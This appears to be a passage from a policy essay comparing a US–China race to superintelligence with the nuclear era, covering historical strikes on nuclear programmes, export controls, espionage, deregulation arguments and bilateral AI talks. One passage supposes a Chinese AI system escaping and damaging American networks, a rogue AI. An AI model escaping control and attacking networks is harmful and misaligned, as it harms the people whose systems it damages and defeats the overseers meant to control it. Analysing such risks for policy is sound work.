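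Fox and colleagues (2020) reran Fuhrmann and Kreps' original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but the large standard error leaves the strength of the effect very uncertain.

More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking. Yet Fuhrmann reports that fear of the military consequences helped persuade the United States not to bomb China or North Korea, and that India worried about condemnation. The findings may differ because the statistical study groups serious plans with actual attacks. It therefore includes states that planned a strike but cancelled it out of fear, which may hide some of the effect of deterrence.

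All three predictors apply to an American attack on a Chinese AI project. The two countries fought each other in Korea, China is autocratic, and their interests often conflict. A Chinese attack on an American project would have less precedent, since the countries without nuclear weapons whose programmes were attacked were all non-democratic. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann describes only one attack on a nuclear-armed country's facilities, in which Iraq, during a war in 1991, fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. We therefore can't judge from the historical record how likely either country is to attack the other's data centres.

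### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project shows that a country can race against a rival that has dropped out. German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so Allied scientists had good reason to fear that Germany would build a bomb first. But in 1942, German officials concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and kept the research small.

The Allies did not know this and kept attacking the Norwegian plant that supplied the heavy water Germany needed for its reactor experiments. Fuhrmann recounts a failed British commando raid in 1942 and a bombing raid in November 1943 that delayed production by a few months. In 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany.

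Late that year, Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because its original purpose was gone, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. By then the project had funding and momentum, and the United States had another enemy. Learning that Germany wasn't racing did not stop the work.

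### The decision not to strike China

In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared a Chinese nuclear bomb and seriously considered using force to prevent it. Analysts of superintelligence worry that states could face the same choice over a rival's AI. According to Fuhrmann, Kennedy's options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs into China and using tactical nuclear weapons against its facilities. In July 1963 Kennedy also had an envoy sound out the Soviet Union about acting together, but its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest.

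A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Less than eight years later, President Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations.

The United States decided against an attack partly because it looked risky and partly because some officials doubted that the bomb would give China much power over the United States. A later study, cited by Fuhrmann, supports those doubts. It examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at forcing rivals to give in. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would have a much stronger reason to attack than the United States had in 1964. But the case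 shows that a government can take a rival's programme very seriously, study how to destroy it and still decide to tolerate it.

### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had sold to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had accepted international inspections of the reactor, but Israel was still not convinced that its purpose was peaceful.

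Experts still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's progress towards a bomb. It clearly stopped Iraq from using the reactor to make plutonium, because France never rebuilt it. But inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to produce plutonium there secretly. After the raid Iraq expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to get bomb material. Fuhrmann notes that some of Iraq's facilities escaped damage during the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were.

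Nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have progressed without the raid. Fuhrmann finds evidence that past strikes delayed nuclear programmes, but notes that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were unusually easy targets. Each depended on one main facility, and neither was close to a bomb. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

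An attack on an AI project could have the same result. The researchers would keep their knowledge and might continue their work at smaller, hidden sites. The attacker would then know less about their progress, and outside safety inspectors could no longer reach them.

### Is the United States racing to superintelligence?

American leaders talk about AI as a race. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

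But "race" can refer to several goals. The 2025 plan covers faster permits for data centres, wider use of AI and exports of American technology, which would all make sense even to someone who expected AI to remain an ordinary industry. The commission only makes recommendations, and private companies still own the leading American projects.

The spending is also ambiguous. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House that they planned to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, which can train stronger models but also serve paying customers. The clearest evidence of a race to superintelligence in the United States is therefore what the companies say they are building. The government supports them and wants them to stay ahead of China, which may have much the same effect as a government plan to build superintelligence, even if officials have no such plan.

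### Is China racing?

China's official plans put more weight on using AI throughout the economy, which analysts call diffusion. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption rather than capability, aiming for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

CNAS finds that China's approach to AGI is a "messy and still-developing mix". AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, although it may never become the central goal. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

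This conclusion is plausible but hard to confirm. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it might emphasise diffusion because it can't yet compete at the frontier, and a larger supply of chips could then change its plans. Public documents also would not reveal a secret state programme. But the United States should not treat a lack of evidence as a sign that China is hiding something. The Manhattan Project shows how easily a country can wrongly assume that its rival is as committed as it is.

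A mistaken belief that China is racing could also become true. If the United States speeds up in response, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that they have to race as well.

### Export controls and espionage

The United States has already tried to slow China down without using force. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The next month the government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023.

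US policy has not been consistent. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A government that expected a lead of a few months to be decisive would be unlikely to sell its rival better chips for a share of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Even so, the decision suggests that the White House weighs the race against commercial interests.

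Since 2023 China has also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in 2025 it added controls on rare earths.

Export controls could make a race safer or more dangerous. Controls that widen the American lead give American companies more room for safety work, if they choose to use it. But controls also show China that the United States wants to keep it behind, which may increase enmity and encourage China to build its own chips or steal what it can't buy.

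Some cases of espionage are publicly known. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. That group was using AI to spy on others, not sabotaging an AI project.

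American analysts are discussing stronger measures. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. It also proposes a scenario exercise on how and when the United States could intervene to block a Chinese AGI project. Chinese officials can read these proposals, which come from a think tank and not the government.

Public evidence probably understates both spying and sabotage, because the most successful operations stay hidden. The known cases show that the rivalry already includes theft and economic pressure, but not how far either government has gone in secret.

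### Race arguments against regulation

The idea of a race has affected domestic politics even without a government project to build superintelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how governments and companies use the idea to argue against safety rules. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual states. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban did not become law.

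Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". The next month OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Both companies stood to gain from lighter rules, so their warnings are weak evidence about China's intentions.

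Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation for speed makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation substantially slows innovation, and the lead improves security more than the lost safeguards would have. He rejects all three premises. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and that environmental rules helped create the electric car industry rather than destroying carmaking.

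The evidence that the American lead is vanishing is now less convincing. In September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed that its newest model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of other leading open models. Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring American model that month, scored 58. This comparison uses a different test from the earlier one, but a lead of nearly 12 points is hard to dismiss. Even a short lead could matter if the first project to reach superintelligence gained a decisive advantage.

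Abiri is more convincing about how much regulation would slow development, because rules differ so much. A requirement to report accidents would cause far less delay than a ban on training larger models, yet "we will lose to China" sounds equally strong against both. The argument also leaves out China's own rules. Since 2023 China has required security assessments of many public generative AI services, mainly to control what they say. To be useful, the race argument would need to compare the estimated delay from a particular rule, in weeks, with the size of the lead.

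### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have also begun to talk about the danger. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

On 25 September 2026, after another summit between the American and Chinese leaders, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the name, but China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, The Express Tribune reported. The difference may be only diplomatic wording, or it could mean that China wants to discuss AI more broadly or doesn't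 want to endorse the American picture of a race to superintelligence.

An incident channel could help when a country does not know whether a rival or a rogue AI has attacked it, the problem players faced in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. If a Chinese system escaped and damaged American networks, Beijing could quickly say that it had not ordered the attack and share what it knew. The United States would still have to decide whether to believe Beijing, and that would be easier if experts on both sides already knew each other.

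Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits how fast either country develops AI. Talks could still lead to inspections, which would help in a trust dilemma, or to the shared benefits and penalties needed for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Companies lead the work on superintelligence, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons, so a treaty between Washington and Beijing would need to bind firms that know more about their systems than officials do. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on special hardware, watermarks or safety procedures that made military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets. But the standards would do little about a civilian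 project that built superintelligence by accident or in order to sell it.

AI is also harder to count and locate. Germany's heavy water came from one plant, and Iraq's programme in 1981 depended on one reactor. But anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights, and the copies look the same whether their owner intends to use them to write software or to plan a war. China's first nuclear test showed the world that it had a bomb, but CNAS warns that AGI may arrive without any single event that outsiders could observe.

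Unlike a stockpile of warheads, AI already brings in billions of dollars, which gives investors and customers a reason to oppose limits and lets companies pay for their own race. But nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, and these have not kept it separate from weapons or conflict. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian purposes. As happened at Osirak, even an inspected civilian facility can frighten a rival into attacking it.

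The most important difference is the danger to the builder. Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated the risk before the first test and concluded that it would not happen. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. A country that held back in the nuclear race mainly feared what its enemies would do with the bomb, whereas a government in an AI race also has reason to fear its own project, even if it is sure to win.
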